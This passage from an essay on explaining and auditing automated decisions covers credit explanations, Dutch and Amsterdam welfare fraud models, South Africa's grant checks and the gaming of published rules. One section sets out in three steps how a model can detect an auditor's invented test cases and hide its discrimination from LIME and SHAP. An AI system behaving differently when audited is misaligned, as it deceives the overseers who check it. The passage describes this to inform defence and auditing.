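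The reasons also depend on the reference applicant. The CFPB's commentary lets a lender compare a refused applicant with everyone who applied or with those who barely passed. Suppose someone who barely passes earns €34,000, owes €8,000, has been in the job for three years and scores 58. Compared with that person, the refused applicant loses 12 points for her time in the job, 2 for her income and none for her debt. The lender could apparently comply with the rule by naming either debt or time in the job as the main reason.

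### The argument about fidelity

Rudin's objection to such explanations is a dilemma: an imperfect match misleads some people, and a perfect one makes the black box unnecessary.

A summary of a model can match most of its decisions and still be wrong for many of the refused applicants, who need an explanation most. Suppose a lender refuses 200 of 1,000 applicants and summarises its model in a few rules that give the same decision for 900 of them. If the model refused half of the other 100, a quarter of the refused applicants will receive rules under which they should have been approved. CK was in a similar position when the company sent her a good score. A lender can at least detect these mismatches by running both the model and the rules on every applicant.

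*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* replies that an approximate account can still help people understand how a system behaves and justify decisions that rely on it. By the same reasoning, an applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know what to check and what to argue, not everything the model does. The EU judges also accepted some simplification, repeating official guidance that companies need not provide a complex explanation or the full algorithm. But they required an account of what the company "actually applied". A summary could meet that requirement while leaving out minor factors, but it should fail if it names the wrong factor.

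Counterfactuals largely avoid Rudin's dilemma. The lender can run the applicant's details through the model again with 12 months instead of 10 and confirm that it approves her. The counterfactual is then completely faithful to the model, yet nobody could use it to score anyone else. But it would not tell the applicant that her debts lowered her score the most, or that the model penalises her twice for combining them with a new job. She might have a good argument that the extra penalty is arbitrary, but she would have to know about it first. With an interpretable model, the lender could show her all four lines of the formula. She could then challenge the rules as well as her data, although borrowers who know the thresholds may also try to game them.

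A lender that uses a black-box model can therefore probably comply with the Dun & Bradstreet ruling by giving accurate counterfactuals and saying which data it used. It is uncertain whether one counterfactual is enough, because the judges said only that the Vienna court could accept this kind of explanation.

Lenders also need a way to tell a good explanation from a bad one, and some common measures are unreliable. Selbæk and Hammer tested explanations by adding up the effects they assign to each input and checking how closely the total matched the model's output for new cases. SHAP did slightly worse than a simpler method based on average curves when the inputs were unrelated, but it did best on real data, where inputs such as income and debt tend to be related. The researchers then damaged some explanations to test whether six quality measures would detect the damage. Two measures that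 give better scores to short or concentrated explanations scored the damaged versions above the originals. A lender that relied on either could send applicants worse reasons.

### Explanations that hide bias

The methods above assume that the lender wants to give an honest account. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed how a dishonest one could hide discrimination from an auditor who uses these tools. LIME and SHAP both test a model on invented people, and many of the inventions are implausible, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Slack's team exploited this in three steps:

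1. They built a model that discriminated, for example by predicting reoffending from race alone.
2. They trained a second model to distinguish real records from invented ones.
3. They combined the two, so that the system discriminated against real people but used a harmless rule whenever it detected an invented one.

The researchers tried this on the COMPAS records and on data about crime and credit. LIME stopped ranking race as the most important factor in the COMPAS system's predictions and instead gave the top rank to a meaningless input that the researchers had added. The technique worked less well against SHAP, but it often hid the bias there too.

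Researchers have since found other ways to mislead auditors. In 2021 Slack and colleagues trained models whose counterfactuals made loans look equally attainable for two groups, but members of the favoured group could get approved with up to 20 times less effort after a tiny change to their data. In 2023 Gabriel Laberge and colleagues cut the apparent importance of a sensitive input by up to 90 percent without changing the model, by selectively choosing the reference applicants for SHAP. Defences have also improved. Zachariah Carmichael and Walter Scheirer (2023) developed a method for detecting models that behave differently on invented people than on real ones.

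An auditor can defend against the 2020 attack more simply by comparing the system's decisions about real applicants from different groups. The system has to discriminate against real people to do any harm, so the bias will show up in those records. However, the auditor needs access to them, and an individual applicant has only her own. A company can also mislead an applicant without these techniques, by sending her a false explanation that she cannot check. The EU court's procedure for trade secrets offers some protection if the authority uses it to check the explanation against the model.

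### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

Research from 2026 casts doubt on how much explanations help people challenge decisions. SmarterArticles reports that three researchers in Germany found that the most popular explanation methods cannot, for mathematical reasons, show whether a decision was wrong. It also reports that the legal scholar Łukasz Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". A systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that research meant to connect these methods with the law mostly fails to do so.

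An explanation computed only from the model and an applicant's records cannot show that the model misjudged that person. Suppose two applicants have identical records, but only one would repay the loan. The model gives both the same score and refuses both, which is a mistake for the one who would repay. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual software use only the model and the records, so with the same settings they also give both applicants the same explanation. An interpretable model has the same limitation, because its formula would produce the same sum for both.

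The conclusion is too pessimistic for other kinds of error. A counterfactual can show that a mistaken starting date decided the outcome, if the applicant knows the true date. A list of the factors used can reveal one that the law forbids. In both cases the explanation shows her where to look, but she needs her own knowledge to recognize the error.

Lenders rarely learn that they misjudged someone they refused, because that person never gets a loan to repay. A lender could estimate how often this happens by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and recording how many repay.

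## Auditing welfare fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

A welfare office that investigates a claimant usually finds out whether its suspicion was justified, whereas a lender rarely learns that it wrongly refused someone. If the office shared the results of its investigations, outsiders could use them to audit the model that picked the claimants. The Dutch national government disclosed almost nothing about its fraud-detection system, SyRI. Rotterdam released a model but withheld the results of its investigations, and Amsterdam released a model and totals of its results.

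### A model the judges could not check

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) linked records from tax offices, municipalities, benefit agencies and other bodies to find people who might be committing fraud. The law allowed it to use 17 broad categories of data, and officials applied it only in what the state called problem districts. If the system flagged someone, the ministry could keep a "risk report" on them for up to two years without telling them.

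The state described the model to the judges in general terms, which appear in the ruling, The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). Each warning sign earned a number of points, with more points for rarer signs, and anyone above a cutoff became a potential hit. One example was a person who rented several lock-up garages and registered several vehicles in a short time. The state called the model a "simple decision tree". If that was true, SyRI resembled COMPAS, in that people could have followed it if the state had published it. But the state would not show the model even to the judges, because citizens might then adapt their behaviour. (The next section examines whether secrecy prevents such gaming.)

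Several civil society groups and a trade union sued, and in February 2020 the court struck down the SyRI legislation for violating the right to respect for private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud could justify some intrusion. Their objection was that nobody outside the government could verify how the system worked:

- They could not tell whether SyRI really was a simple decision tree, because the state gave them nothing objective to check.
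- A person could hardly defend herself against a risk report without knowing what had raised her risk.
- The system might link fraud to poverty or an immigrant background, and nobody could check whether the state had dealt with that danger. The state pointed out that staff looked for false positives, but it kept the final selection secret too.

The judges objected to the lack of insight into the model, "or at least" of other legal safeguards to compensate. They did not say that the state had to publish the model, and they refused to order the state to give it to the claimants. They also criticised the law for not requiring an independent review before each project. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal.

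### Rotterdam's 500 trees

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used its own model to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The city investigated an average of about 1,000 a year. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements. Investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted toothbrushes to find out who lived there.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years getting hold of the system. The city gave the journalists the code, the list of inputs, internal evaluations and finally the model itself. It refused to release the training data for privacy reasons, but accidentally included the records, without names, in the code for some charts it sent.

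The model, which the consultancy Accenture helped to build, added up the results of 500 decision trees with up to nine questions each. Its 315 inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' judgements, even comments on people's appearance. Nobody could follow so many trees, so the journalists experimented on the model instead. They ran two tests on each input. For gender, the tests went like this:

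1. They scored the real people in the training data and compared the shares of women and men with high-risk scores.
2. They made two copies of the data, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and scored both. Nothing else differed between the copies, so gender must have caused any difference in the scores.

In the second test, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to get a high-risk score. When the journalists changed all the inputs that measured language skills, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to get one as people with good Dutch. Age mattered most, and younger people scored higher. When the journalists combined several traits, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to get a high-risk score as a single Dutch man.

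The two tests could give quite different results. Parents were over-represented among high scorers by a factor of almost 1.7 in the first test, but only 1.09 in the second, where the journalists changed only whether a person had a child. Most of the gap therefore came from characteristics that tend to accompany parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. The second test also created some implausible people, such as someone over 60 with a young child, and the model may score them oddly. The journalists repeated the tests on artificial records and got mostly similar results.

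The model was not very good at finding fraud either. The city's evaluation found it only 50 percent better than picking people at random. About 21 percent of recipients in a random sample had broken a rule, sometimes by mistake, so presumably about 32 of every 100 people the model flagged would have broken one. An AI ethicist who reviewed the model's results for the journalists called it "essentially random guessing", which is slightly too harsh given the city's finding.

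### What the journalists needed the model for

Most of the main findings in the Lighthouse Reports investigation came from running records through the model and comparing the scores, although Lighthouse Reports describes the investigation as taking the model apart from the inside. Neither of the two tests required reading the model's decision trees. The first needed only the scores and characteristics of real people. The second needed a way to run the model on altered records, which the city could have provided without handing over the model file.

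Rotterdam's Court of Audit had already used the list of inputs to identify fluency in Dutch as a possible source of discrimination. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have found the biases before using the model by examining its input categories and their history in Dutch welfare. A list of inputs can raise suspicion, but it does not show whether being a woman increases or decreases the score, or by how much. The code contained a script for comparing groups, which the city admitted it had not used.

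Rotterdam paused the model in 2021, although some later accounts credit the journalists with stopping it in 2023. According to a story by Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, external auditors had warned that some of the data could produce biased results and that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them.

Explaining why the scores for young people were so unreliable required the training data, which contained only 52 people under 27. A representative sample of the same size would have had about 880. The model gave its highest scores to young people, even though it had the least information about them.

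Even with this material, the journalists could not find out whether the model was wrong about women more often than about men, because the city withheld the results of its investigations. Without them, the journalists could not rule out that women broke the rules 1.25 times as often as men. The results might not have settled the question, since many investigations began with anonymous tips or targeted a particular group, such as young men in one neighbourhood. A city that investigates a group more will record more violations by it. Results from people chosen at random would have avoided this problem.

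### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out to build a fairer model, called Smart Check. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center, follows the project from its start in 2019. A caseworker normally decides which new welfare applications to send to investigators, who find nothing wrong in more than half of those they receive. The city hoped a model could flag fewer applications and find more errors.

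Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up one readable curve per input, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The 15 inputs included previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indicate a person's ethnic group.

The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's privacy bodies approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients, persuaded the city to drop age and several other inputs but still opposed the model. In March 2022, it wrote that the experiment should stop because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

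For the first test, the model scored a year of recent applications, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. A separate Lighthouse Reports analysis gives the results by nationality:

| First version of Smart Check | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
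| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

By three of these measures, the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants. By the measure in the third row, it was biased against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more likely to be mistakes. The city decided to equalise the measure in the second row, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. On that measure, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly picked women and Dutch nationals.

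Nobody could have read this bias off the model's curves, because nationality was not an input. A curve can show that having many addresses raises the score, but not which applicants have many addresses. The city found the bias by comparing results for different groups, a test that works equally well on a model made of 500 decision trees. The asthma error was easier to see because asthma was an input. The readable model still let outsiders confirm that it did not use gender or nationality, and it let the journalists work out how each fact about an invented applicant changed her score.

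The city reweighted the training data to correct the bias. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had warranted investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to everyone else. This weakened the correlation between nationality and the need for investigation, so the model gained less from inputs that were proxies for nationality. When the city tested the new version, the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

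The correction widened other gaps. Suppose it had brought wrongful flags to 15 percent of each group in the table and left correct flags at about 21 percent of Dutch applicants and 35 percent of the others. Then 42 percent of flags on Dutch applicants would be wrong, compared with 30 percent of flags on others, and the gap between those two shares would have doubled. When one group's applications warrant investigation more often than another's, no model can equalise all four rows of the table. The correction also widened the gap between parents and other applicants, a gap the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal treatment of migrants overall could still hide unfairness to migrant women.

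In 2023 Amsterdam tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22 percent more often than men.

The model probably flagged too many people because the city had set the threshold too low. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice. The reversal is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. If the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of 800 men and about 18 percent of 800 women, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in 13 even if the model were unbiased.

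The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing, but the city official responsible for social affairs ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he could not have justified an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to relying on caseworkers, even though its own analysis had found them biased too. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. His question is fair with regard to bias, but Smart Check had also failed at its basic purpose of sending fewer people to investigators.

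### What each level of access can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal workings, and "outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code, documents and internal evaluations. These terms describe what the auditor may see, not how simple the model is, so journalists with white-box access to Rotterdam's decision trees were still dealing with a black-box model.

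*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit and points out its advantages. Tests of outputs work on any type of model, and they show how the system would really behave. The Dutch audits suggest splitting this level in two, because past results and the chance to run new tests answer different questions:

| Access | What an auditor can establish | Example |
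|---|---|---|
| Past outputs and their results | Which groups the system flags, and how often it is wrong | Smart Check's bias by nationality |
| Running the model on chosen inputs | How changing one fact changes the score | Rotterdam's gender test |
| Model and weights | The exact rule, if the model is simple enough to follow | Smart Check's 15 inputs and their curves |
| Training data and documents | Where a fault came from, and whether the owner looked for it | The 52 people under 27 and the unused script |

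An auditor who has the weights of a complicated model can test it as often as she likes without revealing to the owner what she is looking for. She is also harder to deceive, because an owner who runs her queries for her could use a different model. But calculating error rates requires data on actual outcomes, which the weights do not provide. The Rotterdam journalists had the model, its training data and its documents, but could not calculate any error rates.

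Documents can also mislead an auditor who has nothing to compare them with. Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch algorithm register, marks the system as out of use. As of September 2025, the entry still listed fairer treatment of most groups and better detection than staff as advantages, although the pilot had contradicted both.

Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual applicants' records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. Lighthouse Reports suggests this arrangement as a template for other audits, though it requires some trust in the organization being audited. Amsterdam could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test sets, and some of its new figures differed from those in its bias report, but the journalists saw no sign of tampering.

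### Statistics and appeals instead of access

A welfare office could argue that people don't need access to its model if it publishes good statistics and lets them appeal. Each year it would report how many people it had investigated in each group and how many of them had done nothing wrong, with the same figures for a random sample. This would work for a model of any complexity and would reveal little to fraudsters. The Amsterdam case supports the argument, since the city stopped Smart Check because of its results by group rather than its readable curves. The judges in The Hague also did not rule out safeguards other than disclosure.

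But statistics reveal harm only after people have suffered it, and they provide little information about small groups, such as migrant women in one district. They cover only the groups the office decides to compare, which in Amsterdam did not include parents. Appeals also miss some harms. A person can appeal if the city cuts her benefits, but if investigators search her home and find nothing, she has no decision to appeal. She also cannot object to a model selecting her if she doesn't know that it did.

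A dispute in South Africa shows how little an appeal can help. About 8 million people there receive the Social Relief of Distress grant of R370 (about $23) a month. The social security agency decides who qualifies by automatically checking applicants' bank accounts and government databases. Under the main test, which is simple and public, nobody with an income above R624 a month qualifies. But the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that the system could count any deposit as income, even a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else.

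Applicants could appeal online but could not submit new evidence, so they could not prove that a deposit was a loan. The government conceded in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (High Court of South Africa, 2025) that this process was too narrow. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when stricter rules took effect. The automated checks can't explain the whole fall, because the same rules lowered the income limit from R595 to R350.

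In January 2025 the High Court found several of the rules unconstitutional and ordered the government to accept applications in person. The government appealed. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on August 25, 2026, and had not ruled by November 25, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026).

At the hearing reported in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026), Jason Brickhill, the advocate for the groups that brought the case, said that database errors may wrongly exclude as many as 33 percent of applicants and that the appeal tribunal refuses 99 percent of about a million appeals a month. These are one side's figures, and the high refusal rate could mean that few of those who appeal qualify. But a tribunal that checks the same databases will also refuse almost everyone they wrongly exclude.

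The government's lawyers replied that applicants learn why they were refused and can correct the relevant database, and that staff could never process 15 million people by hand. The Global Center on AI Governance, a friend of the court, argued that each refused applicant needs reasons that are specific to her case and that she can understand. An applicant whose loan the system counted as income would gain little from seeing more of the formula, because the income limit is already public. She needs an official who will look at the loan agreement and can reverse the decision.

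## Gaming of published rules in Colombia, Kenya and heart transplantation

Officials who keep a model secret often argue, as the Dutch state did about SyRI, that people would game it if they knew how it worked. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Colombia, where records of about 18 million people cover the periods before and after local officials received a welfare formula.

### Colombia's poverty score

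In the early 1990s, Colombia began directing more of its social spending to poor families. To identify them, it created SISBEN, a census of the poor. Interviewers went door to door in poorer neighbourhoods and asked about each family's home, schooling, income and possessions. A computer program turned the answers to about 24 questions into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100 (least poor). An urban family with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance, and several other benefit programmes later used the same score.

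The central government supplied the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality ran its own interviews and processed the answers. Sometime after July 1997, municipal officials received the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the urban scores from 1994 to 2003. They found no clear jump at 47 in the early years. Starting in 1998, far more people scored just below 47 than just above it, and the gap grew until 2003.

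Most of the scores matched the recorded answers, so whoever lowered them had usually changed the answers rather than the final number. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people in one day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but their recorded answers about schooling, earnings and possessions were the same, and they all scored 31. Across the country, Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97 percent scored below 47, compared with half of those in a 1993 national survey. By their rough estimate, someone changed the scores of about three million people, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. The cost was about 7 percent of the health and social security budget.

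The researchers checked several innocent explanations for the jump:

- The formula might naturally produce more scores just below 47. They counted how many of the roughly 16 billion possible sets of answers lead to each score, and the count changes smoothly around 47.
- The recession of 1999 might have made more families poor. But household surveys from 1997 and 2003, in which people gained nothing by lying, showed no jump when the researchers applied the same formula.
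- Officials might have become better at finding poor families. But the mix of poorer and richer neighbourhoods they visited stayed fairly constant, and the municipalities that interviewed later were no poorer.

Politics explains the pattern better. The jump was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only among interviews from the six months before a new election. This suggests officials lowered scores to win votes.

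The timing is strong evidence against giving officials the formula, but it doesn't isolate the formula's effect. Many Colombians had at first thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and politicians had arranged more interviews before elections. Once voters learned that they needed a score of 47 or less, they had a new reason to want low scores. Officials also had the program that calculated the scores, so even without the pamphlet they could probably have found low-scoring answers by trial and error, though with more effort.

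In 2003 the government introduced a new questionnaire and kept the new formula secret. Camacho and Conover cite research that found manipulation under that version too, this time by individuals.

The harm is less certain than the budget figure suggests. A family just above the line was still poor. In the 1993 survey, people with a score of 47 had an average income of about $49 a month, compared with $36 for those who scored 25 or less and $682 for those who scored 75 or more. Camacho and Conover acknowledge that if the extra recipients needed help, the manipulation may have done some good. If they got benefits through political connections, they probably took resources from families in greater need.

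### Heart transplants and the choice of treatment

Colombian officials gamed the score by recording false answers, whereas American heart doctors can raise a patient's priority by changing the patient's treatment and recording it accurately.

Since 2018, the United States has divided adults waiting for a donor heart into six tiers of medical urgency, up from three. A patient's tier depends heavily on which device is supporting her heart. A balloon pump, a temporary device that inflates and deflates in the main artery, puts her in the second tier. A long-term implanted pump puts her in the fourth, a lower priority than such patients had before. According to a study cited in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026), the share of patients with a balloon pump before their transplant rose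 from 7.0 to 24.9 percent after the change. A balloon pump can reduce the blood supply to the abdominal organs, and longer use is associated with bleeding.

Anagnostides and colleagues consider this kind of gaming rampant, but the increase alone cannot show how many patients received a pump they didn't need. If the figures count only people who got a heart, part of the increase would have happened without any change in treatment, because the new rule moved balloon-pump patients ahead of others. Some doctors may also have had good medical reasons for choosing the temporary device.

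A patient who moves up the queue makes others wait longer, whatever the doctor's reasons. Patients in the most urgent tier have little time to spare, since the median time to a transplant is 26 days and the median time to death is 36. If most doctors escalate treatment, the order of the queue changes little, but more patients face the risks of the device, and a doctor who doesn't escalate puts her own patient at a disadvantage.

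Keeping the rule secret would not solve this problem, because doctors would soon notice which patients were getting hearts. Patients would also be unable to check that the system was treating them fairly. The harm comes from a badly chosen input. The rule uses the doctor's choice of device as evidence of how sick the patient is, but the doctor wants her patient to get a heart. Publishing a rule does much less harm when its inputs are hard to change. CURB65, for example, adds a point at age 65, and patients cannot change their age.

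Anagnostides and colleagues recommend relying more on inputs that doctors cannot easily change. Doctors must already justify a device with measurements of the patient's condition, but the researchers think this leaves too much room for gaming. A continuous score, which the United States already uses for lungs, would remove the large reward for crossing from one tier to the next. If the formula counted devices, a doctor could still raise a patient's score by choosing a different one.

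The transplant system also has an exception with no published threshold, and people seem to have exploited that too. The regional organisations that distribute organs decide when to skip the official order to save an organ from waste. The kidney models described earlier were meant to guide this decision. The organisations skipped the order for 2 percent of kidneys in 2020 and 18 percent in 2023, yet the number of discarded organs rose over the same period. Skipping the order saves them work and has tended to favour richer patients. After federal officials began to scrutinise the practice in 2025, the rate fell from 20 percent in 2024 to 9 percent by early 2026. Anagnostides and colleagues want fixed, published conditions to replace this discretion.

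### A phone app in Kenya

If developers expect gaming, they can design a rule to withstand it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested this in Nairobi with 1,557 smartphone owners. Many Kenyan lenders decide on small loans by analysing how applicants use their phones, and the researchers built an app that collected similar data. Financial regulations prevented them from making real loans, so they paid people for looking like a certain kind of person:

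1. In some weeks, participants used their phones as usual, which showed their normal behaviour.
2. In others, the app paid them for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. This showed how easily people could change each one.
3. In the last part of the study, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it guessed that the participant was, say, a high earner. Some participants saw only the offer, while others also saw the formula and a calculator for trying out different numbers.

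The formulas had at most three inputs and were short enough for a small screen. An example in the online appendix of Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) starts at 200 shillings, adds 5 for every ten calls made, and subtracts 1 for every ten texts sent and 1 for every ten texts sent or received in the evening.

To predict how far people would change their behaviour, the researchers compared the payment with the trouble of earning it. Suppose a woman normally makes x calls a week and the rule adds β to her score, which is also her payment, for each call. If she makes x* calls instead, she gains:

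βx* − (c/2)(x* − x)²

The number c measures how hard it is for her to change. Because the second term is squared, each further change costs more than the last. An extra call adds β to her payment and about c(x* − x) to her trouble, so she stops when the two are equal:

c(x* − x) = β

x* = x + β/c

If x is 10, β is 2 and c is 4, she moves to 10 + 2/4 = 10.5 calls, averaged over several weeks. Her score rises by 2 × 0.5 = 1. The extra trouble offsets (4/2) × 0.5² = 0.5 of that gain, leaving a net benefit of half a point.

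If c were 4 for everyone, this would do no harm, because every score would rise by 1 and a lender could subtract it. But some people can change more easily than others. Someone who also makes 10 calls but has a c of 1 moves to 12, and his score rises by 4. The lender now sees different scores for two people who normally behave the same way.

Some behaviours are also much easier to change than others. The researchers estimated c, measured in US cents, at 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made. By the formula above, paying a tenth of a cent per text or call would produce about three extra texts a week but only a fifth of an extra call.

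A standard program chooses the weights that best predict income from people's normal behaviour, x. The robust program chooses the weights that best predict it from x + β/c, which is how people will behave once those weights are in use. It therefore tends to rely less on inputs that are easy to change. The rules for guessing income paid these amounts, in US cents, on top of a fixed sum of about $3:

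| For each | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Call made | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Text sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Text received | +0.065 | 0 |
| Text sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.121 |

The researchers measured each rule's typical error, which is the gap between what the app paid people and what it would have paid if it had known their true characteristics. Across income, intelligence and the other characteristics they tested, the results were:

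| | Formula hidden | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule cut its performance by 23 percent, with a standard error (the typical size of chance variation in an estimate) of 5.9 percentage points. With the robust rule, the loss was 9.3 percent, with a standard error of 4.2 points. Both figures use the hidden standard rule as the baseline. The robust rule performed about 11 percent worse when disclosed than when hidden.

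Before anyone gamed it, the formula for income explained less than 3 percent of the variation in people's incomes. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage after disclosure could have been due to chance. A real lender would probably have a better model, and its customers would have more to gain and more time to learn how to game it. The experiment is good evidence that developers can reduce the harm from disclosing a rule, but its percentages may not apply to a real lender.

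Many companies keep their rules secret and retrain them as behaviour changes. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case in which gaming was easy for some people. The standard program first relied on the input that was easiest to game. After retraining, it no longer relied on that input, so people stopped changing it, and the next retraining brought it back. Each version looked accurate on the latest data but did badly once people responded to it. The robust rule was less accurate on the original data but far more accurate in use.

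### Why hiding a rule can cause more mistakes

In Kenya, both rules were more accurate when participants did not know the formula, and people who tried to guess it often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. But research on strategic classification, the study of models whose subjects change their inputs to get a better result, has found conditions under which secrecy makes decisions worse.

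Suppose a bank wants to approve everyone whose true score is at least 50, and each applicant is willing to make the effort to raise her score by up to 5 points. If the bank publishes a threshold of 55, all applicants with true scores of at least 50, and only those, will be able to reach it. The bank makes no mistakes, but applicants with true scores between 50 and 55 have to waste effort raising them.

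If the bank hides the threshold, an applicant with a score of 52 might guess that it is 53 and raise her score by one point. Another applicant with 52 might guess 58, decide that she can't reach it and do nothing. The bank refuses both, even though it set the threshold at 55 expecting applicants like them to reach it.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the resulting loss the "price of opacity":

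price of opacity = error rate with the rule hidden − error rate with the rule published

A positive price means the bank makes fewer mistakes by publishing its rule. The price can also be negative, because a published rule makes mistakes too, and applicants' wrong guesses about a hidden rule may cancel some of them. Suppose the published rule would be wrong about 5 percent of applicants, and hiding it changes the decision for 12 percent. At most 5 of those 12 percentage points can be corrections, so at least 7 are new mistakes, and the error rate rises by at least 2 points. In general, hiding the rule increases mistakes whenever the share of decisions it changes is more than twice the published rule's error rate.

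Ghalme and colleagues tested this on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American lending website. They simulated the responses of applicants who tried to work out a hidden rule from a sample of earlier decisions. Hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen few decisions, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. The lender's rule was designed on the assumption that applicants knew it exactly. A lender could adjust its threshold to allow for applicants' wrong guesses if it could predict them, but hiding the rule makes them harder to predict.

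By this definition, the price of opacity in Kenya was negative even for the robust rule, probably in part because payments there changed gradually with behaviour. Someone who guessed wrongly lost a few cents, whereas a borrower who stops just short of a threshold gets no loan.

Any benefit of secrecy may also fade as people compare results. In simulations in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), people shared the decisions they received, and about 5 percent of their reports were wrong. Within 100 reports, the accuracy of a hidden decision tree fell to what it would have been if everyone had known the tree.

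Secrecy can also lead to more mistakes when the decision-maker is still improving its rule. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) considers a decision-maker, such as a university, that hides its current admission rule from applicants who know the earlier ones. Applicants prepare for a weighted average of the old rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that followed it. In the worst case, the university makes about 1/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes as it would if it published the current rule, or about ten times as many when γ is 0.9.

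The extra mistakes happen because applicants keep preparing for the old rules after the university has corrected them, until enough decisions under the new rules outweigh the old decisions they remember.

Secrecy also makes it harder for the university to learn from its mistakes. When the rule is public, an applicant who can't meet it has no reason to change her application, so the university sees her true record. If it rejects her and she later turns out to have been a good candidate, it knows what kind of record it undervalued. When the rule is hidden, she may have changed her application in vain, and the university can't tell what her original record was. Shao and colleagues show that this can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by as much as k, the largest number of different records that applicants could make look the same.

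These results describe the worst case and assume that some rule would classify every applicant correctly. A university that used such a rule from the start would make no mistakes even if it kept the rule hidden. But organisations that rely on secrecy often change their rules to stay ahead of gaming, and the extra mistakes occur when they do.

A decision-maker can also disclose part of a rule. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) studies a system that tells people only a range of possible rules. The developer chooses the true rule and the range together to make decisions as accurate as possible after people respond to the range. This could help a lender, but an applicant who knows only that the threshold is between 50 and 60 can't tell whether the lender applied it correctly to her.

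### Whether a model that people can game is badly designed

Rudin answers the argument for secrecy differently, saying that if people can game a model, it was probably badly designed. A good credit score should improve only when the borrower becomes more likely to repay, so publishing how it is calculated would encourage the behaviour the lender wants.

Existing credit scores don't always meet this standard. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021), which Rudin co-wrote, describes a borrower who is praised for using little of her credit and also warned that having fewer than five accounts makes her look risky. She could open accounts she doesn't need, which wouldn't help her repay a loan. The paper's model for home equity loans requires the predicted risk to move in only one direction as certain inputs rise. This makes its advice more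 consistent, but an input such as the number of accounts could meet the requirement and still be easy to game.

Rudin's argument works best for heart transplants. The designers of the tiers used treatment as a sign of urgency, and doctors could change a patient's treatment even if the patient was no sicker. Better inputs would remove much of the problem, and the rule could stay public.

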